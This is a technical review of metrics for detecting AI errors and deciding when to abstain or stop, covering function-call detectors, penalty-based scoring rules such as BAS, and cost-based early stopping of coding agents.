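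Sequence likelihood includes brackets and other tokens required by the format. Ye and colleagues tried a version that uses only the tokens that determine which functions the model calls, how many calls it makes, and which parameters and values it uses. They compared the two versions on ten sets of requests: the four tasks, four combinations of them, and two sets that include unsolvable requests.

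The median change in AUROC across the eight models was positive on four sets, negative on four and zero on two. It never exceeded 0.017 in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Average PRR across the models improved on all ten sets, by 0.01 to 0.05 with a 30% limit and by 0.01 to 0.06 with a 50% limit. Normalized AURC improved on seven sets by 0.01 to 0.04, stayed the same on two and got worse by 0.01 on one.

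The next table shows averages over the models for the four solvable tasks combined.

| Detector | AUROC | Normalized AURC | PRR, 30% limit | PRR, 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Sequence likelihood, meaningful tokens | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy, exact matching | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by structure | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

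Semantic entropy grouped by structure has a lower AUROC than plain sequence likelihood but a higher PRR at the 30% limit. The same is true on all eight sets of solvable requests, where its PRR is 0.02 to 0.04 higher. Someone who expects to reject few calls and has only these two detectors would therefore choose differently depending on the metric. The meaningful-token version of sequence likelihood, if available, is ahead of semantic entropy on the combined tasks.

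These gains make little practical difference. About 13% of the calls in the combined tasks were wrong. By a rough calculation, at that rate a PRR gain of 0.04 at the 30% limit lowers the error rate among executed calls by an average of 0.4 percentage points. That means about three fewer wrong calls when the operator executes 850 out of 1,000.

Ye and colleagues suggest that PRR responds more than AUROC because it depends only on the most suspicious calls, which the new version may rank better. That is plausible, but part of the contrast comes from comparing medians with means. Mean AUROC also rose on nine of the ten sets, by 0.01 or 0.02, so a few models with larger gains may account for much of the improvement under either metric. They didn't test the PRR gains for significance, and because the sets share many of the same requests, improvement on all ten is weaker evidence than it would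 be if the sets were independent.

The improvement in calibration is larger. On the combined tasks, a smoothed version of the expected calibration error fell from 0.147 to 0.091, and it fell on nine of the ten sets. Plain sequence likelihood mostly overstates the chance of error, since each extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) also found in early experiments that including irrelevant tokens made calibration worse. Of the original scores, the probability of the least likely token was the best calibrated, with an error of 0.075, although its AUROC was lower than sequence likelihood's.

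### One threshold for several tasks

Ye and colleagues combined the tasks because an operator may have to use one threshold for all of them. A model's accuracy on a mixture is the weighted average of its accuracy on each task, but this isn't true of AUROC. AUROC compares wrong calls with correct ones, and in a mixture the two can come from different tasks. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) splits it into two parts:

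AUROC on the mixture = *s* × AUROC within tasks + (1 − *s*) × AUROC between tasks

Here *s* is the share of wrong–correct pairs in which both outputs come from the same task. Testing each task separately gives no information about the second part.

In the first table, the average token score does better than the least likely token by 0.02 to 0.06 on every separate task, but worse by 0.01 when the tasks are combined. Mixing tasks can also make a detector look better. Ye and colleagues scored each call by its length as a deliberately crude baseline. Length had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.58 on the separate tasks but 0.61 on the mixture, probably because requests that need several calls produce longer outputs and more mistakes.

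The effect can be much larger. Suppose half of all calls are lookups and half are payments, and half of each kind are wrong. A detector gives correct lookups an error score of 0.1, wrong lookups 0.2, correct payments 0.5 and wrong payments 0.6. Its AUROC is 1 on each task but 0.75 on the mixture, because every wrong lookup scores below every correct payment. A threshold low enough to stop the wrong lookups would also stop all the payments. A second detector with an AUROC of 0.8 on each task and the same distribution of scores for both would also have an AUROC of 0.8 on the mixture, which is higher than the first detector's.

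In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) looked for such reversals among 35 detectors applied to one language model's answers on four question-answering tasks. In 239 pairs, one detector won on every task in the test data, but in 66 of those pairs the other won on some mixture of the tasks. The search covered every possible mixture, including extreme ones, so it doesn't follow that 28% of ordinary comparisons would reverse. Many of the reversals also depended on how the answers were marked. All 66 disappeared after the researchers rescaled each detector's scores to have similar distributions on every task.

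Conversely, a high AUROC on a mixture of tasks can come entirely from differences in difficulty between them. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. An agent attempts two tasks ten times each, failing once on one and nine times on the other. A detector that scores each attempt with its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 overall but 0.50 within each task. It could help decide which task needs a stronger model, but not which attempt at a given task to stop.

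*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) therefore averages AUROC over separate datasets instead of pooling them. This suits an operator who ranks outputs only within each dataset or sets a separate threshold for each. Ye and colleagues consider separate thresholds generally impractical, but such thresholds may be feasible for function calls, because the software knows which function the model has chosen before executing it. However, finding enough labelled calls for each function is difficult. If all functions share one threshold or one review budget, the right test pools their calls, provided each function's share of the calls is the same as in use.

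### Calls that can't be undone

All the metrics in this benchmark weight every wrong call equally. Subramani and colleagues contrast a search for the wrong tennis player, which only misinforms the user, with a command that should delete one file but deletes the whole file system. Their own metric explicitly penalizes wrong calls.

In a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of 1,000 calls are wrong, and 90 of those wrong calls are lookups and 10 are payments. The operator can hold back 100 calls for checking, and the checks catch every error among them. Detectors C and D place different wrong calls in the held group. Both rank the calls within that group at random, and do the same for the calls outside it.

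| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lookups caught, out of 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong payments caught, out of 10 | 2 | 8 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Remaining damage if all errors count as 1 | 38 | 62 |
| Remaining damage if a wrong payment counts as 50 | 430 | 160 |

C catches more errors than D at every budget short of checking everything, so it scores better on AUROC, PRR and normalized AURC. But the errors D misses do less damage in total if a wrong payment is more than five times as bad as a wrong lookup.

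An operator can also keep the same detector and rank calls by the probability of error multiplied by the damage an error would do. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a mix of read-only, reversible and irreversible actions. Ranking by the product roughly halved the area under a risk-coverage curve that weighted errors by damage, compared with ranking by probability alone. Ranking by damage alone did almost as well as the product, so most of the gain came from knowing how much damage each action could do, not from detecting errors. These proportions depend on the damage values assumed in the simulation.

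Calibration matters more when calls are ranked by this product. Ye and colleagues conclude that recalibration can't change which detector is preferable if it keeps the scores in the same order, but that no longer holds when damage differs between calls. Suppose a lookup has a 40% chance of being wrong and a payment has a stated chance of 1%, but a wrong payment is fifty times as bad. The products are 0.4 and 0.5, so the payment ranks first. If the payment's true chance of error is 0.5%, its product is only 0.25 and the lookup should rank first, even though the correction doesn't change which call is more likely to be wrong.

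Estimates of damage could start from labels on the tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, has labels for read-only and destructive tools, but its specification treats them only as hints. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 tools on a five-level scale of reversibility, with 62% in the read-only class and 21.5% in the least reversible class. These ratings are provisional. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the originals, and most of the others were higher. Waghmare and Sufi also keep reversibility separate from severity, since an action can do serious harm before anyone reverses it.

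## Answering or abstaining when wrong answers carry a penalty

Ranking function calls by probable damage requires estimating that damage. A question-answering test can instead set the penalty for a wrong answer in its scoring rule. One such rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t* / (1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence target between 0 and 1 that the test's designer chooses.

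Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right. Its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering has an expected score at least as high only when *p* is at least *t*. This is Chow's rule, which defers when the chance of error exceeds 1 − *t*.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
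|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

Penalties for wrong answers are common in human exams. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding them to the main benchmarks for language models and stating the confidence target in each question's instructions. (The text gives the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, but the paper's formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten influential benchmarks it reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model could only gain by guessing. The paper argues that one model could adapt to every penalty if the penalty were stated. Otherwise, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no model that makes mistakes can be best for every penalty.

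The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), concedes that a test without a stated target is closer to ordinary use, because users rarely state one.

### How a penalty reorders models

Even a small penalty can change which model scores higher. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered only 16.0% correctly, but it also got only 20.8% wrong because it abstained on most of the rest. With a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a target of 50%, o4-mini averages −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05, so a model that never answered would beat both. GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini at any target above about 8%. When the instructions told the models to make their best guess,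 GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, which shows that its lower accuracy in the first test came from caution rather than from knowing less.

Current models show the same reordering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a leaderboard for factual knowledge, reports a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the rule above with a target of 0.5. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy but came third on net score. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score but was not in the top three for accuracy.

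The leaderboard also gives Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate as 11%, which here means wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. Readers can use these figures to estimate how often each model was wrong and what it would have scored under heavier penalties.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong answers | about 22% | about 5% |
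| Net score (penalty of 1) | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | about 2 | about 45 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | about −130 | about 18 |

By this calculation, Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice for targets below about 35% and Gemini 4 Carbon above that. The last two rows hold only if neither model would answer differently under a heavier penalty.

A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by rarely answering, so a low rate is not enough to lead the net score. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but was not in the top three for net score.

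Earlier versions of the leaderboard showed similar changes of order. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy but third once wrong answers counted against it. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Grok 4 first for accuracy, while Anthropic led the penalized index because its models hallucinated less. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, argues that the penalty aligns scores with a model's practical usefulness. That is true for a user whose confidence target is near 50%, but one who needs 90% confidence would want the last row of the table.

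### Averaging over every target

A developer often doesn't know which target users will have, so *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) averages the score over all targets from 0 to 1, weighting each equally. Computing this average, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), requires a stated confidence for each answer, which is one minus the stated chance of error.

Suppose a model gives an answer with confidence *s*. A user who trusts that number accepts the answer if their target is at most *s* and otherwise treats it as an abstention, which scores zero. The average over all targets is therefore the sum of the scores for targets between 0 and *s*. If the answer is right, each of those users gets 1 point, so the total is *s*. If it is wrong, the penalty can be rewritten as

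−*t* / (1 − *t*) = 1 − 1 / (1 − *t*)

and integrating this from 0 to *s* gives

*s* + ln(1 − *s*)

The logarithm makes confident errors very expensive:

| Stated confidence | BAS if right | BAS if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.75 | −0.64 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 99.99% | 1.00 | −8.21 |

The metric's expected score is highest when the stated confidence, *s*, equals the true chance of being right, *p*. The expected score is *s* + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *s*). For an answer that is 90% likely to be right, stating 90% scores 0.67 on average, compared with 0.43 for stating 50% and 0.08 for stating 99.99%.

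### Twelve models with self-reported confidence

Wu and colleagues asked twelve language models to answer questions from SimpleQA, MedQA (medical exam questions) and AIME (a mathematics competition), and to give a confidence for each answer. Most of these models are well behind those of late 2026, so the comparison is more useful for learning about metrics than for ranking models.

All twelve models scored above zero on MedQA (0.39 to 0.76) and below zero on SimpleQA (−3.86 to −0.48). On SimpleQA, a user with a randomly chosen target would have done worse by relying on a model's stated confidence than by ignoring the model. AIME had the widest spread, from −6.52 for Phi-4 to 0.57 for GPT-oss.

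Some models that look alike on calibration error or AURC have very different scores:

| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Llama 3.3 | 19.4% | 0.681 | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| SimpleQA | Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | 0.74 | −1.26 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 0.842 | 0.89 | −3.86 |
| SimpleQA | Mistral Small | 10.9% | 0.826 | 0.89 | −1.63 |
| AIME | Llama 3.3 | 8.3% | 0.528 | 0.82 | −3.81 |
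| AIME | Mistral Medium | 30.0% | 0.548 | 0.50 | −1.42 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the gap between Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium to Llama's more frequent errors at close to 100% confidence. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 99% to 99.99% more than doubles the loss under BAS, but it hardly changes ECE and changes AURC only if it alters how answers rank by confidence.

For a user whose target is 75%, however, the two errors are equally bad, because the user accepts both wrong answers and loses 3 points for each. The extra loss comes entirely from users with targets between 99% and 99.99%, who lose between 99 and 9,999 points for one error. Llama's lower score therefore matters only if someone with such a target would rely on the model.

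BAS also has no lower limit, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%. One error at that cap cancels the points from about eight correct answers. The test includes only 60 AIME problems, so one such error lowers a model's average by 0.14. Grok-3 Mini was more accurate on AIME than GPT-oss (85% against 75%), with the same AURC and a slightly lower ECE, but its BAS was lower (0.48 against 0.57). That difference is smaller than the effect of one error at the cap, and the uncertainty on Grok-3 Mini's score is ±0.44. The results also depend on the choice of cap, since raising it to 99.9999% would increase the largest penalty for an error from 8.2 points to 12.8.

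### What recalibration can and can't recover

Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with one that matches past results. Wu and colleagues used isotonic regression, which finds the conversion that best fits the observed share of correct answers without reversing the order of any two answers ranked by confidence. The conversion can still merge neighboring values into ties.

In the running example, detector B's BAS can change substantially while its ranking of the answers stays the same. B assigns 100% confidence to the 60 answers it considers safest, and all of them are right. Of its other 40 answers, 75% are right. If B assigns 75% confidence to each of those 40, its BAS is 0.76. If it assigns 95%, the score falls to 0.68, and at 99% it falls to 0.54. AUROC and AURC are the same in all three cases.

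On SimpleQA, recalibration removed nearly all the losses for the five models that Wu and colleagues tested. The last column below shows the BAS a model would get if its confidence in every answer equaled its accuracy in the main comparison.

| Model | BAS before | BAS after | BAS with one constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
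| Llama 3.3 | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| GPT-oss | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |

The recalibrated scores do about as well as giving every answer the same confidence. Almost all of the improvement came from lowering confidence to match the models' poor accuracy on this test, so that most users would ignore their answers. The stated confidences were little help in identifying which answers were right. An operator could have achieved nearly the same improvement by measuring each model's accuracy and deciding not to use it.

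This kind of repair needs little data. With ten labelled answers, GPT-oss's BAS improved from −0.66 to −0.07, and with 50 it reached zero. A large difference in raw BAS between two models may therefore matter little to an operator who can label a few dozen answers, but it matters more for a chatbot whose users see the raw confidence.

Changing how the model states its confidence can also help. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and kept the most probable one, its score rose from −2.97 to −0.25. Accuracy and AURC stayed about the same.

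An operator who wants to gain more than this needs a detector that ranks answers better. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of improvement in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, answered trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and then judged whether each answer was true. One filter recalibrated those judgments on 500 labelled examples. The other used a copy of the model trained on 8,000 labelled answers to judge correctness, with its scores recalibrated in the same way. Both filters judged the same answers, at targets of 65% and 85%.

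The trained filter accepted 30.9% of answers on average, compared with 20.2% for the recalibrated one, and the error rate among accepted answers was 14.5% instead of 23.0%. Recalibration alone could not have produced both improvements. But on a second dataset, NQ-Open, where Terven and colleagues kept the calibration from TriviaQA, even the trained filter scored below a system that always abstained.

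### The same decisions with a different average

BAS punishes confident errors severely, but a small change to the scoring rule shows that this severity doesn't come from decisions about answering or abstaining. Wu and colleagues present the severity as an advantage over the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). They say BAS is derived from such decisions and the Brier score is not.

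Terven and colleagues use a version of the original rule with every score multiplied by 1 − *t*. A correct answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t*, and abstaining still earns zero. At any given target, multiplying all scores by the same positive number can't change which choice is best or which of two models scores higher, so a user should still answer when the chance of being right is at least *t*.

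Averaging over targets now gives a different result. For an answer with confidence *s*, the average is

*s* − *s*² / 2 if it is right

−*s*² / 2 if it is wrong

Write *z* for the outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Both lines are then equal to *z* / 2 − (*s* − *z*)² / 2, and averaging over all answers gives

(accuracy − Brier score) / 2

The worst possible error now loses half a point instead of an unlimited amount, although every user still makes the same decisions. The Brier score can therefore also be derived from answering and abstaining, once the accuracy term is included. Two detectors that score the same answers have the same accuracy, so this average ranks them by Brier score alone.

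Wu and colleagues give an example in which two models tie on one average but not on the other. Each model gets two of four questions right. The first has 1% confidence in one of its correct answers, and the second has 99% confidence in one of its wrong answers. Their other confidences are 90% for correct answers and 10% for wrong ones. Both models have a Brier score of about 0.25, so they score equally under the rescaled rule. The first model's BAS is 0.22, and the second's is −0.46.

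The choice of scale can also reverse the order of two perfectly calibrated detectors. In the running example, suppose A and B both state accurate probabilities:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| BAS | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Average with the rescaled rule | 0.426 | 0.413 |

The two rules rank A and B the same way at any single target. A is better for targets below 86%, where a missed error is less than seven times as bad as an abstention, and B is better above 86%. B's advantage is largest for targets above 95%, where a user can accept 60 of B's answers but none of A's. BAS gives those targets full weight, but the rescaled rule multiplies their scores by less than 0.05, so A's advantage at lower targets outweighs B's advantage at higher ones.

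Both averages treat all targets as equally common, but they differ in how much each user has at stake. Under the original rule, a correct answer is worth 1 point to everyone, and a user with a target of 99% loses 99 points for an error. Under the rescaled rule, the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1 point for every user. Neither scale is correct in general, but the original suits users who benefit equally from correct answers and differ only in how much errors hurt them.

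Wu and colleagues prove that reporting honest confidence still gives the best expected score under any weighting that gives some weight to every target, so the need to encourage honesty is no reason to prefer equal weights. The rescaled rule is equivalent to weighting each target by 2 × (1 − *t*), which turns BAS into accuracy minus the Brier score. The alternatives they tested all put more weight on high targets, and the most extreme lowered GPT-4o's score on AIME from −5.1 to −13.6.

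### Whether models act on a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues' proposal assumes that a model can adjust its answers once it knows the penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a stated penalty, ranging from 0.1 to 100, for a wrong answer. The questions came from GSM8K and two harder sets, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields).

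A penalty of 10 makes answering worthwhile only above 91% confidence, and a penalty of 100 only above 99%. The models still answered almost everything. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, so higher confidence does not explain why they kept answering. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then decided for the models when to abstain, keeping each answer only if the model's stated confidence reached the threshold implied by the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved every model's score at penalties of 10 or more. With scores scaled to make different penalties comparable, GPT-5-mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17.

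All ten models still scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. An external threshold can fix the models' failure to act on their confidence, but not their overconfidence. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, at −0.004, probably because its average confidence was only 51% and the threshold blocked nearly all of its answers.

Kalai and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with larger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and described the rule as partial credit for abstaining, which gives the same incentives as a penalty. The models generally abstained more as the target rose from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Stating the rule also improved their scores at a penalty of 1:

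| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For the last column, the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated rule, this check lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Grok 4 falling from 49% to 36%. The check raised every model's score at a penalty of 1, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

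However, the models did not become cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check. These results may differ from Wang and colleagues' because the models were stronger, the questions were simpler or the rule was worded differently. Kalai and colleagues found similar results in a small test where they described the rule as a penalty, which makes the wording a less likely explanation.

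Training a model to abstain doesn't necessarily make its abstention rate adjustable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, studied TruthRL, a training method that rewards correct answers, penalizes errors and scores abstentions in between. They found that retraining the model with different rewards for abstaining hardly changed the share of questions it answered. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to abstain at stated targets, using four variants of the training procedure, and found no consistent gains.

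Zhang and colleagues instead trained the model only for accuracy and used a separate probe with an adjustable threshold to decide when to abstain. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, this method's error rate among accepted answers was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's when both answered the same share of questions. It did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons, so the evidence that it makes fewer errors is modest. Its clearer advantage is that an operator can change the threshold when the penalty for an error changes, without retraining the model.

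## Stopping coding agents that are likely to fail

An operator who stops a coding agent early saves what the rest of the run would have cost. That saving has to cover the price of the monitor and make up for false stops, which end runs that would have succeeded. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) counted these costs for small trained monitors and for large models acting as judges. In one test, the judge that ranked failures best raised the cost of each solved task by a third, while a small monitor that ranked them only slightly better than chance lowered it a little.

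### Learning from finished runs

StopLoss learns from runs whose outcome is already known. Liang and colleagues used runs by GPT models on SWE-rebench, a set of real programming issues with tests that check whether the agent's fix works. They cut each run into windows of up to three steps, where a step is one action by the agent and the resulting output. They labelled every window from a failed run "abort", even if nothing had gone wrong yet. Windows from successful runs were labelled "continue" or, at the very end, "deliver". They then trained language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict the label, using 61,315 of these windows.

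In use, the monitor first runs at step 5 and then every three steps. Each time, it reads the last three steps and the step number. The error score is the probability it assigns to "abort", one of its three labels. The monitor writes no reasoning, so each check costs about $0.0002, even though the main version averages five copies of Qwen2.5-7B. A second version uses Qwen3-8B.

Six large models served as judges, reading the same windows and giving the chance of failure as a percentage. Three GPT models judged runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, and three Claude models judged runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The runs came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python issues, and from the Python part of the harder SWE-bench Pro. All the runs had already finished, so Liang and colleagues calculated what each monitor would have saved and lost by stopping them early.

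Liang and colleagues chose each monitor's threshold using a separate set of successful runs. For each of those runs, they took the monitor's highest score at any check, because one high score is enough to stop a run. They then set the threshold so that it would have stopped at most 5% of the runs, which meant at most four of 90 for the GPT agent.

### Ranking failures at equal spending

Failed runs tend to last longer and cost more, so a detector could get a high AUROC just by tracking how much the agent has spent. Liang and colleagues therefore sorted the windows into four tiers by spending so far, computed AUROC within each tier and averaged the results to get a "tier AUC". A score that only counts steps had a tier AUC of 0.47 to 0.53, which is close to chance. The small monitors scored 0.56 to 0.62, and the judges 0.60 to 0.75.

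Tier AUC can still reward a monitor for recognizing hard tasks instead of failing runs, because each agent attempted each task only once.

### Cost per retained solve

The study's main measure of cost is

cost per retained solve = (execution cost + monitoring cost) / (successful runs that the monitor did not stop)

To see when a monitor lowers this figure, let *C* be the cost of running every task to the end and *S* the number of tasks solved that way. The monitor avoids a share *g* of the execution cost, costs a share *m* of *C* itself, and stops a share *r* of the runs that would have succeeded. Total cost is then *C* × (1 − *g* + *m*), and the number of solves is *S* × (1 − *r*). Dividing by the original *C* / *S* gives

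new cost per solve / old cost per solve = (1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*)

This is below 1 when the share of execution cost avoided (*g*) exceeds the monitoring share (*m*) plus the false-stop rate (*r*).

When Claude Opus 5 judged the Sonnet runs on Verified, it saved 16.0% of the execution cost, but its checks added 44.9%, and it stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. The cost per successful run was therefore (1 − 0.160 + 0.449) / (1 − 0.043) = 1.347 times what it was without the judge, which matches the reported rise of 34.7%.

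The table shows the best-ranking judge in each of the four settings next to two of the small monitors.

| Benchmark and agent | Monitor | Tier AUC | Successful runs kept | Failed runs stopped | Monitoring cost | Change in cost per retained solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.633 | 91.8% | 20.2% | $33.20 | +116.8% |
| | StopLoss (main) | 0.622 | 99.0% | 5.0% | $0.44 | −4.5% |
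| | StopLoss (Qwen3-8B) | 0.605 | 97.7% | 5.0% | $0.43 | −1.8% |
| Verified, Sonnet | Claude Opus 5 | 0.747 | 95.7% | 32.3% | $127.13 | +34.7% |
| | StopLoss (main) | 0.561 | 100% | 0% | $0.44 | +0.2% |
| | StopLoss (Qwen3-8B) | 0.563 | 99.7% | 2.0% | $0.42 | −1.1% |
| Pro, Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.657 | 86.8% | 29.0% | $15.36 | +59.3% |
| | StopLoss (main) | 0.614 | 72.2% | 43.5% | $0.20 | −24.2% |
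| | StopLoss (Qwen3-8B) | 0.621 | 84.0% | 37.7% | $0.21 | −25.7% |
| Pro, Sonnet | Claude Opus 5 | 0.695 | 95.3% | 31.1% | $34.59 | −26.5% |
| | StopLoss (main) | 0.579 | 91.6% | 19.8% | $0.30 | −30.6% |
| | StopLoss (Qwen3-8B) | 0.608 | 83.2% | 31.1% | $0.23 | −48.1% |

A judge ranked failures best in all four settings, but every small monitor cost less per retained solve than any judge. The most extreme case is GPT-5.6 Sol on Verified, where the checks cost more than the $28.44 spent on the runs themselves.

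These reversals depend on prices and settings that could easily change. Opus 5 cost about 8 cents per check on Verified. The windows were short, so by a rough calculation most of that went to the judge's reasoning, which the study had set to high effort. Opus 5 would have broken even if it had made the same decisions at about a quarter of the price. On Pro, where its checks cost 2.6 cents and the runs it watched were more expensive, it lowered the cost per retained solve by 26.5%.

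The small monitors' gains on Verified are also fragile. On the Sonnet runs, the Qwen3-8B version's 1.1% saving comes from stopping just three of 425 runs, two that would have failed and one that would have succeeded. The main version stopped nothing, so its 0.2% rise comes entirely from running the monitor. On the Luna runs, the main version stopped nine runs, six of which would have failed.

### Similar ranking, different false-stop rates

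On the Luna runs, StopLoss ranked failures about equally well on both benchmarks, with a tier AUC of 0.622 on Verified and 0.614 on Pro. But the same threshold, meant to stop at most 5% of successful runs, stopped 1.0% of them on Verified and 27.8% on Pro. Of the 70 runs it stopped on Pro, 40 would have succeeded.

One possible reason is that longer runs face more checks, and each check adds to the risk of a false stop. How much it adds depends on whether it stops the same runs as the other checks. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two checks that each let 98% of successful runs continue. Together they let 98% continue if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. The rate for whole runs therefore can't be calculated from the rate at each check alone. StopLoss avoids this by setting its threshold on each run's highest score,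 but that works only if new runs resemble the calibration runs in both length and scores.

Successful Luna runs had a median of 13 steps on Verified and 16 on Pro, which means three checks on Verified and four on Pro. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra check contributed to the false stops on Pro, but its contribution was probably small. If the checks were independent, a per-check rate that produces 1.0% false stops over three checks would produce only 1.3% over four. Reaching the 27.8% on Pro would require a rate of 7.8% at each check. Chance in the calibration sample can't explain the increase either, since four stops in 90 runs are compatible with a true rate of at most about 10%. Most of the increase must come from higher scores for successful runs on Pro.

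AUROC can't detect such a shift because it depends only on the ranking. An operator who moves a monitor to a new codebase therefore needs finished runs from that codebase to reset the threshold, even if the monitor still ranks runs as well as before.

### What a lost solve is worth

StopLoss lowered the cost per retained solve on Pro by 24.2% even though most of its stops were wrong. This can happen because the metric improves when a monitor stops any expensive run, including one that would have succeeded. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks, nine of them for $1 each and the last for $11, an average of $2. A monitor that wrongly stops the last run after $1 lowers the cost per retained solve to $1.11, a 44% cut. A simple spending limit, which doesn't detect errors at all, would have saved the same amount.

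The metric also leaves out what a solve is worth to the operator. On Verified with Luna, letting every run finish cost $28.44 and solved 306 tasks, or about 9 cents each. StopLoss reduced the total by about $1.55 after monitoring costs, but lost three solves. It therefore saves the operator money only if a solve is worth less than about $0.52, and a bug fix that saves an engineer a few minutes is worth more than that.

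More generally, a monitor pays for itself when

value of a solve < average cost of a solve × (*g* − *m*) / *r*

If a solve is worth exactly its average cost, this reduces to the earlier condition, *g* > *m* + *r*. Using cost per retained solve therefore amounts to valuing each lost solve at only the average cost of a solve. Anyone who gains from running the agent must value a solve at more than that, so the metric understates the loss from false stops.

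For each monitor, the next table gives the highest value of a solve at which using the monitor is better than no monitoring. The values are multiples of the average cost of a solve.

| Benchmark and agent | Monitor | Change in cost per retained solve | Solves lost | Highest value at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Luna | StopLoss (main) | −4.5% | 3 of 306 | 5.6 times average cost |
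| Pro, Luna | StopLoss (main) | −24.2% | 40 of 144 | 1.6 times |
| Pro, Sonnet | StopLoss (Qwen3-8B) | −48.1% | 18 of 107 | 3.4 times |
| Pro, Sonnet | StopLoss (main) | −30.6% | 9 of 107 | 4.3 times |
| Pro, Sonnet | Claude Opus 5 | −26.5% | 5 of 107 | 6.4 times |

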